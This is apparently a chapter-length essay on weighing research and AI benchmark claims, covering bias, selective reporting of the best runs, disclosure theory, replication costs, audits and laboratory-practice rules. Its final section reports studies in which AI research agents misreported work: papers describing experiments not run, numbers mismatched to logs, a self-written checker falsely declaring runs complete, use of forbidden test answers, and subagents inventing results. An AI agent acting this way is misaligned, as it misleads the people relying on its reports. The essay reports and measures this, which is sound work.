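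A better study cannot undo this. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply to critics, gives the highest share that any study can reach as 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*). In this example it is 56%, even for a study so large that it never misses a true effect or finds a false one by chance.

Readers can also see a biased selection of results when nobody has misbehaved. Suppose ten teams independently test the same hypothesis without bias, and a reader hears only that at least one found an effect. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With the same starting odds of 0.25, the hypothesis is only 38% likely to be true, compared with 80% if a single team had tested it and found an effect.

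In some fields the starting odds are very low. Ioannidis imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a barely significant result makes a variant 12 times as likely to be involved, but the chance that it is involved is still only about one in 830. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) cite a survey of early research of this kind, in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and diseases replicated consistently, even though each had been studied at least three times.

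A successful replication makes a finding considerably more credible. In the example with 20% bias, an unbiased replication with 80% power would raise the chance that the finding is true from 47% to 93% if it succeeded and lower it to about 16% if it failed.

According to Ioannidis, bias tends to be greater where researchers have more freedom in design and analysis and where they have a financial interest in the result. He gives artificial intelligence methods as an example of a field where analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only their best results.

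### The best of five runs

An AI model rarely gets the same score twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words.

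Suppose a model averages 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. A developer runs the test five times and publishes the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 2.9 points too high. The best of two runs adds 1.4 points on average, and the best of twenty adds 4.7.

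All five scores are genuine, so checking the logs of the published run would reveal nothing wrong. A re-run would score 2.9 points lower on average. If a rival model is equally good and its developer ran the test once, the first developer still has a five-in-six chance of reporting the higher score, because it made five of the six runs and reports its best.

Bjarnason and colleagues note that reported improvements are often only 2 to 3 points, and they recommend averaging several runs of each task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar advice, and warns that a comparison between two single scores remains unreliable even if the *p*-value is small.

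The spread can be much larger on a small set of tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pass rate on the easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. The model solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks (56%) at least once and seven (22%) every time, so a developer could report either percentage depending on what it counted as success.

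Developers can also choose among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard on which Meta's Maverick had come second. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against a previously equal opponent. Some of that gain could come from finding a better model, but the researchers also entered several versions on the real site and found an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

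Developers choosing their best run probably does not explain most of Donahue's five-point gap between developers and outsiders. The standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, so developers would have to choose the best of nearly 30 runs to gain that much.

### A reassuring result

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability. A test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the test misses it in 60 of them. The other 800 don't have it, and the test correctly detects nothing in 760 of them. So 820 models get a null result, meaning that the test detected nothing, and 60 of those have the capability. A null result therefore lowers the chance that a model has the capability from 20% to about 7%.

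Now suppose the developer explains away 30% of its positive results, for example by deciding that the model must have seen the answers before, and reports them as nulls. This moves 42 dangerous models and 12 safe ones into the group with nulls, so the chance that a model in that group is dangerous rises to 102 in 874, or about 12%.

Questioning a positive result does harm only when it leads the developer to dismiss a real detection. If the developer dismissed exactly the 40 false alarms and nothing else, a null would still mean about a 7% chance of danger. Real detections are more likely to be dismissed when staff investigate alarms closely but never ask whether a null came from a badly run test. Ioannidis calls the burying of positive findings "reverse bias". He thought it was probably less common than ordinary bias in medical research, though he had no good large-scale evidence. A company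 that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer nulls, so reverse bias is the greater worry in its safety tests.

A second null helps if it comes from an independent test. If that test has the same error rates as the first, it will miss 18 of the 60 dangerous models that the first one missed and clear 722 of the 760 safe ones. The chance of danger falls from about 7% to about 2%. But if both tests have the same blind spot, the second will miss all 60 again. This could happen if both use the same weak harness, or if models deliberately fail both. If the second test repeats all the results of the first, the chance stays at about 7%, and more such tests would not change it.

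Most pairs of tests fall in between. If neither test can detect 30 of the 60 models and the second test catches 70% of the other 30, 39 dangerous models remain and the chance is about 5%.

### Admissions against interest

People give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. Bayes' rule shows why, and how much extra weight the statement deserves.

Suppose the developer in the last example reports half of its positive results, true and false alike, as nulls. It will then report the capability in 35% of cases where the model has it and 2.5% of cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is still 14, the same as for a developer that reports everything, so a positive report still raises the chance of danger from 20% to 78%. But a null is much less informative, lowering the chance only to 14%, compared with 7% for a null from an unbiased developer.

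An admission can be stronger evidence than an ordinary positive result if the speaker tried hard to find something wrong with the finding before admitting it. If the developer's checks remove 80% of false alarms but only 20% of real ones, the likelihood ratio rises to 56 and the chance of danger to 93%.

OpenAI made an admission against interest when it reported contamination in GPT-5.2, but this harmed the company less than it might have, because the same audit also found signs of contamination in its rivals' models.

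An apparent admission may serve the speaker's interests. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, list several reasons why managers reveal bad news, including wanting a reputation for openness and fearing that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. A firm may also be glad to report weak demand if the news discourages competitors from entering its market. Similarly, a statement that a model is dangerously good at hacking may attract customers who want a powerful model. Before giving an admission extra weight, a reader should ask whether the speaker would have preferred the claim to be false.

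### What silence shows

Some economists have argued that withholding information shouldn't work, because the audience will assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing or be vague. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty.

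Economists call this unravelling. Smith illustrates the steps with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their averages. Employers will then assume that a silent student has an average of 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 does better by revealing theirs. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only students with the lowest possible average have nothing to gain from revealing it.

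In the same year, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a developer ran 20 comparable tests and published ten, the other ten scores are probably no higher than the lowest published score.

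The argument needs several assumptions:

- The audience can verify what the speaker discloses.
- Disclosure costs little or nothing.
- The audience knows that the speaker has the information.
- The audience draws the sceptical conclusion.

Milgrom points out that the third assumption in his model is a strong one, because it means the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

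Outsiders usually can't tell whether someone who stays silent has nothing to report or is hiding bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one, investors face this problem because a manager who has no information can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that managers would disclose good news and hide bad news.

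Suppose half of the students have no certified grades and cannot prove it. By Smith's formula for this case, students with grades above about 2.83 will reveal them, and the rest will stay silent. Employers should then assume that a silent student has an average of 2.83, and about 29% of the silent students are hiding a grade. If only 10% of students have no certified grades, the threshold falls to about 2.48, and 68% of the silent students are hiding a grade.

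A missing benchmark score reveals more when the developer is likely to have run the test. If the developer reported the benchmark for its last three models and every competitor still reports it, its absence is a bad sign, but the absence of an obscure benchmark means very little. A reader can ask the developer for a list of all the tests it ran, including unreported ones.

Audiences also tend to be too trusting. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal a piece of information to receivers. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

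### Several partly reliable sources

Often a reader doesn't know how reliable a source is, and has to judge the source and the claim at the same time. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* analyses a simple version of this problem, in which an instrument is either completely reliable, with probability *r*, or worthless. A worthless instrument gives a positive report with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The same model can describe people.

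In this model, a second positive report raises belief more when it comes from a new source than from the old one only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half. If there is a 30% chance that a source is reliable (*r* = 0.3) and a 10% chance that a worthless source would say yes (*a* = 0.1), the product is 0.63. Starting from a 20% chance that the claim is true, two positive reports from the same source then raise it to 92%, while one each from two sources raise it to 87%. A worthless source would seldom say yes twice in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the source is reliable.

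This result assumes that an unreliable source makes a new random guess each time. A laboratory with a contaminated chemical, or a benchmark with a faulty scoring program, will make the same mistake again. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the random guesses with a consistent bias and found that the usual advice to prefer a different source holds again. A second report from a source with such a bias adds nothing. Claveau also gives the neutrino experiments OPERA and ICARUS as an example of partial independence, since they had separate detectors but used the same beam.

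Real sources are rarely worthless or perfect. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models for assuming that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information, and proposes a model that treats reliability differently. Someone using the simpler models has to decide whether the errors they are worried about are more like random guesses or a fixed bias. For a re-run with the same tasks and scoring, a fixed bias is usually the safer assumption.

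Bovens and Hartmann also found that further favorable reports from the same source can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a new colleague has an even chance of being careful, and a drug has an even chance of working. He puts the drug through two tests. A working drug passes each test 30% of the time, and a useless one passes 5% of the time. If he is careless, he reports a pass 90% of the time regardless of the result. After he reports one pass, the chance that the drug works is 56%. After he reports two, it falls to 53%. Two real passes would be strong evidence that the drug works, but a careful colleague would rarely see them even with a working drug. The two reports therefore lower the chance that he is careful from 50% to about 5%.

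*Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by the same two philosophers, shows that agreement between independent sources can have the opposite effect. Suppose exactly one drug in a set blocks an enzyme. Each of two laboratories has a 30% chance of having identified it, and otherwise names a drug at random. A single laboratory's answer has a 48% chance of being right if the set has four drugs, and a 31% chance if it has 100. But if both laboratories name the same drug, the chance that they are right is 71% for the set of four and 95% for the set of 100, because they are much less likely to agree by accident when there are 100 drugs to choose from.

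### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Few readers could say whether *u* is 5% or 30%, and someone who wants to reject a report can always choose a low prior. Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that there are more false findings than many people suppose, but they call Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They argue that his model weakens the evidence from studies so much that no study could provide more than modest support for a claim. Ioannidis replied that the findings in his examples have anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics have also called his assumptions pessimistic.

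The table shows the chance that a positive report is true for a range of guesses, with power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Odds before the report | No bias | *u* = 10% | *u* = 20% | *u* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a 9% chance) | 62% | 36% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.25 (a 20% chance) | 80% | 59% | 47% | 39% |
| 1 (a 50% chance) | 94% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

The critics are right that the headline claim depends on the inputs. Whether a finding is more likely true than false changes from cell to cell in the table, so the formula alone cannot prove that most published findings are false. But in every row, moderate bias considerably lowers the probability that a finding is true, especially when the claim was unlikely to begin with. Whatever the prior, a report that a reader would have received 20% of the time even if the claim were false cannot multiply the odds that the claim is true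 by more than five.

When a test finds nothing, its false-alarm rate hardly matters. In the earlier example, the rate was 5% and the chance of danger after a null result was 7%. That chance would still be about 7% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and would rise only to 9% if it were 20%. The detection rate matters much more. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the chance of danger would be 12%, and if it caught 90%, the chance would be under 3%. A reader of a reassuring result should therefore ask how likely the test was to find the problem. For a positive result, the more important number is how often the same report would have appeared if the claim were false.

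The prior matters in both cases. With a 10% prior, the null result leaves a 3% chance of danger, and with a 40% prior it leaves 17%. A reader who would act differently at 3% and 17% needs a better estimate or a further check. The comparison between the two kinds of second test depends less on the prior, because a test that merely repeats the first one's results adds nothing whatever the prior is.

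Where replication projects have covered similar reports, their success rates can replace some of the guesses. The projects mostly tested published positive findings, so the rates already include the effects of low priors and selective reporting. A reader who starts from such a rate and then multiplies the odds by the original study's likelihood ratio counts the same evidence twice.

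## Choosing between acceptance, a cheaper check and a full replication

Knowing how likely a report is to be true isn't enough to decide whether to check it. The decision also depends on how much a mistake would cost, how likely the check is to find it, and the price of the check. A check is worth buying if

*chance the report is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from acting on it > cost of the check*

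Suppose a manufacturer reads that a new catalyst will cut its energy bills. If it refits its plant and the report is wrong, it will lose $500,000. A laboratory offers to replicate the tests for $20,000, and the replication would have an 80% chance of catching an error. If the report has a 10% chance of being wrong, the replication is worth 10% × 80% × $500,000, or $40,000, and the manufacturer should buy it. If the chance is only 3%, the replication is worth $12,000, which is less than it costs.

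Even if the chance of error is 3%, the manufacturer shouldn't accept the report without checking it. For $1,000, an engineer could review the logs of the original tests. The review would find 40% of errors, which makes it worth $6,000. At these prices, the replication pays for itself when the chance of error is above 5%, and the log review when it is above 0.5%.

The manufacturer could also review the logs first and pay for the replication only if the review finds nothing. The table adds the cost of the checks to the average loss from errors they miss. It assumes that the replication is equally likely to catch an error whether or not it shows in the logs.

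| | 10% chance of error | 3% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Log review only | $31,000 | $10,000 |
| Replication only | $30,000 | $23,000 |
| Log review, then replication | $26,200 | $22,560 |

At 10%, doing both is cheapest, because each check catches errors the other misses. If the replication would also catch every error found in the logs, doing both would cost $30,200, slightly more than the replication alone.

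The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the replication would fail a good catalyst 20% of the time, and giving up a good catalyst would cost the manufacturer $100,000 in savings. At a 10% chance of error, false alarms would cost an average of 90% × 20% × $100,000, or $18,000. That lowers the replication's value from $40,000 to $22,000, barely more than its price. A check is worth nothing if the manufacturer would refit the plant whatever the result. But a firm that couldn't survive losing $500,000 should pay more for a check than the value the rule gives.

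Rough estimates are often enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. The colleague who picked a drug from the parasite spreadsheet for a two-year animal study had a 73% chance of picking a false hit. If the study costs $300,000, a retest that takes an afternoon is worth more than $100,000, even if it would expose only half of the false hits.

### Published rules for choosing what to replicate

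Researchers who study replication have proposed similar rules for funders and scientists who can't replicate everything. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines the replication value of a claim as the value of knowing whether it is true, multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. Uncertainty is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the claim is equally likely to be true or false. One of the paper's example formulas for uncertainty is 1 − 2|0.5 − *P*|, where *P* is the chance that the claim will replicate. If we treat the chance that the catalyst report is right as *P*, a 10% chance of error gives an uncertainty of 0.2, and a 3% chance gives 0.06.

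For reports that are more likely right than wrong, this measure ranks claims in the same order as the chance of error multiplied by the loss. The two measures differ for a report that is 90% likely to be wrong, which also has an uncertainty of only 0.2. The low value makes sense because nobody should act on such a report without a check, so the benefit of checking comes from the 10% chance that the result is right.

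Replication value is calculated as if a check would remove all doubt, so it is an upper limit on what a real replication is worth. For the catalyst, a perfect check would be worth 10% × $500,000, or $50,000, compared with $40,000 for the real replication. Isager and colleagues point out that a claim can be important and uncertain and still be a poor target for replication. If the doubt comes from a bad research design, a faithful replication will repeat the design and leave the doubt in place, as it would with a dye in Ruth's tablet.

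Scientists don't seem to think much about cost when they choose what to replicate, or at least they rarely write about it. Isager reviewed 85 published replications, 68 of which explained the choice of study. Of these, 52 mentioned the importance of the topic and 51 doubts about the existing evidence, but only four mentioned low cost or feasibility.

A trade association or public funder should also pay for some replications that no single recipient of the report should, because each recipient counts only its own loss. Suppose 40 manufacturers are considering the catalyst, each with $500,000 at stake, and the report has a 3% chance of being wrong. The $20,000 replication is worth $12,000 to each of them, so none will buy it alone. If they shared the result, it would be worth $480,000 to the group.

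Zwaan, Etz and colleagues argued in *Making Replication Mainstream* that replication should be a normal part of research. In their reply to critics, which Isager and colleagues quote, they saw no need for special rules about what to replicate and thought researchers should follow their own interests and expertise, as when choosing original questions. That may suit a scientist who enjoys the work, but it doesn't help a funder choose between applications. Isager and colleagues mention a Dutch programme that could support only about 10% of the replications researchers proposed.

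### Replications or new studies

Some researchers object that replications use money that would be better spent on new studies. *The Costs and Benefits of Replication Studies*, a commentary by Coles and colleagues on Zwaan's article, answers that such disputes are about costs and benefits, which both sides should state in numbers. In *The Costs and Benefits of Replications*, Lakens (2018), a coauthor of that commentary, discusses the complaint that replication is "just too costly" for large field studies and studies of hard-to-find participants. He replies that this means little until someone compares the cost with the benefit. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered independent confirmation valuable enough to have two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, with separate teams.

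Lakens argues that the choice depends on how many published findings are false. If many are, replicating them stops others from building on mistakes. If theories usually make correct predictions, researchers will learn more from a study that extends an earlier finding than from one that repeats it.

How much a study is worth depends on what people do with its findings. In the previous section's example of biased research, a new study had a 16.8% chance of producing a true positive finding and a 19.2% chance of producing a false one, so a published positive finding was 47% likely to be true. Suppose a true finding is worth $100,000 to the people who use it, and a false one costs them $100,000. If people act on every positive finding, a new study is worth about −$2,400 on average. An unbiased replication of an existing finding, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, is worth about $35,000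 if people act on the finding only when it replicates.

Suppose instead that a true finding is worth $500,000, while a false one still costs $100,000. The new study is worth about $65,000, but the replication adds only about $4,000, because acting on the existing finding would make sense even without it. The objection is therefore sound in fields where a true finding is very valuable and false ones do little harm, but much weaker where people spend heavily on a finding before they discover that it is false.

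This comparison is rough, partly because someone could replicate the new finding too. Isager and colleagues say their own model can't be used to choose between a replication and a new study, because it is hard to put a value on a question nobody has studied. Feldman argues in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability* that such calculations miss some benefits of replication, including finding errors in the original materials and clarifying the theory.

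### Cheaper checks

The easiest check uses only the report itself and tests whether its numbers are consistent with each other. In the reading experiment, each group had 30 students and each student got a whole number of answers right. A group's average could be 7.13 or 7.17, but not 7.15, because no whole number divided by 30 rounds to 7.15. Checking averages this way is called the GRIM test. A program called statcheck similarly recalculates *p*-values from the other statistics in a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used statcheck to check about 250,000 *p*-values, and that about half of the papers had at least one inconsistent result.

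The same arithmetic works on benchmark scores. A single run through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with one mark per question, can score 83.3% or 83.8%, but nothing in between. Neither Xiaomi's 83.7% nor Artificial Analysis's 83.5% for MiMo-V2-Flash can therefore come from such a run. Both are probably averages of several runs, which would be harmless, but a reader can ask whether they are. Consistency checks catch typing errors and carelessly invented numbers, but they miss any error that leaves the numbers compatible with each other, including mistakes in how the testers collected the data.

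Looking at the raw data or logs, the check that Coleman stopped making, takes longer and needs the author's cooperation. It can reveal that participants are missing, that the author left out failed tests, that numbers don't match the report, or that records don't exist. It doesn't reveal anything nobody recorded, such as the noise in the reading experiment, and a careful fraudster can invent raw data too.

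A re-analysis goes further by recomputing the result. It catches more errors if the second person writes new code instead of reusing the original. If the reading researcher's spreadsheet formula leaves out the last row, opening the same spreadsheet on another computer will give the same wrong average. Writing a new formula takes longer but would expose the mistake, although neither approach catches faulty data.

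Re-running a random sample produces some new data for a fraction of the price of a full replication. Suppose an AI developer publishes its model's answers to 1,000 questions, and an outsider re-marks 50 of them. The outsider has a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake if one mark in 20 is wrong, but only about a 39% chance if one in 100 is wrong. If the outsider instead puts the 50 questions to the model again and compares the overall scores, the margin of error for a model that scores 80% is about 11 points either way. That check is precise enough to expose a wildly inflated score like Reflection 70B's, but not an exaggeration of three points. The outsider also has to choose the questions, and should wait until the developer has published. Otherwise the developer could take special care with the questions it expects someone to check.

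Using a second analyst takes more work, because a skilled person has to work out how to answer the question from the data without seeing the first analyst's method. This catches conclusions that depend on a debatable choice, such as which participants to exclude. The independent analyses in SCORE showed that such choices often change the size of an effect. But if the data are faulty, both analysts will be wrong, and they may make the same questionable choice if they have the same training.

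### Planted test cases

To use the rule, a recipient has to know how likely a check is to find an error. One way to measure this is to plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 20 of 25, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 93%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI research systems. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. AI auditors then had to find the altered claims by checking claims against the records of the work. They were more accurate with the records of DiscoveryAgent, the system the paper introduces, than with those of the other two. That comparison is self-reported, but the method is useful regardless of which system does best.

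The LIGO and Virgo collaborations once planted a fake gravitational-wave signal, called a blind injection, in their own detectors. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space that change the distance between the detectors' mirrors, which are several kilometres apart. A few authorised people could secretly move the mirrors to imitate a passing wave, and their colleagues knew that they might do so. In September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, and the physicists nicknamed it the "Big Dog". They spent about six months analysing it and prepared a paper announcing it. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was a blind injection.

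A blind injection tests the people as well as the equipment. It showed that the collaboration could recognise a signal, measure it and agree on what to write without knowing whether it was real. It also gave everyone a reason to look for faults before announcing anything. But a successful injection mainly shows that the team doesn't miss signals. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary noise might fool them. And because the people who planted the fake wave calculated it from existing theory, the test couldn't reveal a mistake in that theory.

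### Random audits

Checks can be useful for more than the reports that are checked. If authors know that their reports might be checked, this can discourage them from misreporting, and then it isn't necessary to check every report.

Suppose an author gains 1 unit by misreporting. An auditor checks a share *q* of all reports, chosen at random, and an audit detects misreporting 80% of the time. An author who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of 9. The author then ends up 9 units worse off with probability 0.8*q*, and 1 unit better off otherwise. The average payoff from misreporting is

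(1 − 0.8*q*) × 1 − 0.8*q* × 9 = 1 − 8*q*

The expected gain from misreporting is zero when *q*, the share of reports audited, is 12.5%, and negative when *q* is higher. With 1,000 reports and audits at $20,000 each, auditing just over 12.5% costs about $2.5 million, compared with $20 million to audit them all. In general, to deter misreporting, the auditor has to check a share of at least *G*/[*d*(*G* + *P*)], where *G* is the gain from misreporting, *P* the penalty and *d* the chance that an audit detects it.

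| Change to the example | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| An audit detects only 40% of misreporting | 25% |
| Misreporting gains 5 instead of 1 | 45% |
| The penalty is 1 instead of 9 | 62.5% |
| Authors who are caught only lose the gain | Over 100%, so no number of audits is enough |

The penalty is usually what limits how well random audits deter misreporting. A laboratory close to bankruptcy can't pay a large fine, and a researcher on a short contract may have left before anyone notices. If Hardwig was right that penalties for misconduct are weak, audits would have to be very frequent to deter anyone. The calculation also assumes that authors can't tell which reports the auditor will choose. If the auditor always looks at the headline result, authors can safely misreport everything else.

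An auditor can also punish honest authors by mistake. If the auditor wrongly condemns 5% of the honest reports it checks, honesty becomes a little less attractive, and the share of reports that must be audited rises to about 13%. About seven of every 1,000 honest authors would then be wrongly penalized, which makes a severe penalty hard to justify.

Penalties may make authors more careful, but they can't deter honest errors, which authors don't know they are making. In the example, the auditor never looks at 87.5% of the reports, so any honest errors in them remain.

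Audits are also hard to keep going. Once they work, nearly all authors are honest, so an auditor who applies the earlier rule to one report at a time will conclude that no audit is worth its cost. But if the auditor then stops, authors will again have an incentive to misreport. The auditor therefore has to commit to an audit rate in advance and keep to it, even after years of finding no misreporting.

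### An institution built to avoid repetition

Governments already have a system for accepting the results of chemical safety tests without repeating the tests. They developed it in response to a fraud.

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was one of the largest commercial laboratories testing drugs and pesticides on animals in the United States. Manufacturers paid for the tests and sent the results to regulators, who mostly accepted them as written. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, became suspicious of an IBT study of an arthritis drug. Investigators then found that IBT staff had reported tests nobody had done and replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. Regulators eventually rejected most of the IBT studies they audited, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

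The FDA responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own version in 1981. The rules mainly concern records and responsibility. A laboratory must write a plan before starting a study, and a named study director answers for the whole study and signs the report. Staff must sign and date the raw data, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. A quality assurance team that takes no part in the study checks the work, and the laboratory keeps the data and samples in an archive.

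Each country has an authority that inspects its laboratories, typically every two or three years. It also audits individual studies by tracing the numbers in the final report back to the raw data. Inspectors from other countries review how well each authority does this, and a government that doubts a foreign study can ask that country's authority to audit it.

Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to good laboratory practice and the OECD's standard test methods, the other members must accept the data and may not demand a repeat. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have also joined. If a two-year rat study costs $2 million and ten countries would otherwise each require their own, accepting one study saves $18 million and spares several thousand animals.

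The governments accept the laboratory's numbers, but they can still decide for themselves whether the chemical is dangerous and whether to allow its sale. The inspections give them reason to believe that the laboratory got the numbers it reported, and the standard methods give them reason to expect that another laboratory would get similar ones.

Good laboratory practice doesn't make a study well designed, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of a test too insensitive to detect the harm in question. Some academic toxicologists complain that regulators give studies that follow it too much weight compared with university research, which rarely follows the same rules but may use more sensitive methods. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory. The system depends on agreed methods and on inspectors with a legal right to enter laboratories, so it would be hard to copy in a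 field where researchers invent a new method for each study.

### AI agents as research colleagues

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results as it goes. Researchers now give agents whole studies to run and write up. These reports can be unusually easy to check, because software can record every command and output, and anyone with the files can rerun the code.

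Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to follow up 15 scientific papers, most of them by researchers at US national laboratories. An author of each paper proposed an unpublished direction and listed what a good follow-up would need. The agents' 135 submissions took about 1,943 hours to produce, or roughly 14 hours each. Evaluating them with GPT-6 Astra as the judge took only about 63 hours, or roughly 28 minutes per submission.

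Astra failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent hadn't done. Only three agents had any papers pass: Astra itself with 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

One failed criterion was enough to fail a paper, and many of the faults look more like carelessness than fraud. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that ran them. It then wrote a checker using the same incomplete list, so the checker could not detect the missing four and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

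Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked more closely at the numbers in these papers. They labelled 211 numerical results from 18 submissions and could not match 53 of them to a proper source. Forty-seven of the 53 were in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or gave a rival method's result as their own. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though the agents may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

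Somebody has to match each reported number to the run it is supposed to come from. Searching the files for the number isn't enough, since that check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Re-running the code wouldn't help much either, because the code may be correct and someone may have copied the wrong result into the paper.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. It approved 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were properly supported. But 80 of the numbers it didn't approve were also fine, so a person needs to check any number it doesn't approve, and the lack of approval is not evidence of misconduct.

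Because Astra was grading its own submissions along with its competitors', the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them and Astra had passed six, though both ranked OpenAI's agents highest. That ranking shows no sign that Astra favored its own submissions, but the failure rate clearly depends on the judge. Claude also worked in different software, so the difference in pass rates may not be due entirely to the model.

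Claude Opus 5.5's own papers show why it matters which numbers are checked. Astra gave them high integrity scores, but the matching program could trace only 14% of their numbers. Astra had checked only two or three number-related criteria per paper, mostly about headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the headline numbers may be right while many of the others have no clear source. They haven't confirmed this, but checking numbers drawn at random from the whole paper would be a simple test.

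*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, used two AI models to review the complete logs of 300 agent runs and found at least one violation of research integrity in 299. Over half of the violations were misleading reports of the work or exaggerated claims about its contribution. On 60 other runs that human experts had annotated, the system found 83% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87% of its findings matched theirs. That is about twice the catch rate of the engineer in the catalyst example. The researchers had deliberately made some violations easy to commit, for example by leaving the test answers where agents could find them, despite instructions not to use them, so ordinary projects might have fewer violations.

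Complete logs also expose selective reporting, which is nearly invisible in most human research. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests for this by making AI systems log every trial. A log of only the published run would not show the selection, as with the developer that published the best of five scores.

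In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found much less misreporting. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both. But when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more impressive conclusion. The agents dropped their more marketable claims as the evidence turned against them. In five cases a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check its subagents, caught all five.

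The same model, Opus 4.8, failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 of its papers. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception in favour of a better story, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between the text and the work. An agent can make many such mismatches without being deceptive. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two papers, and the instruction to double-check may have prevented some errors.

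Their agents mostly made mistakes when drawing conclusions from their results. One tried a few ways to detect a change in data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". Checking its numbers against the logs would not have revealed this mistake. The AI reviewer that the agent consulted did raise many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and it never recommended accepting a draft. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

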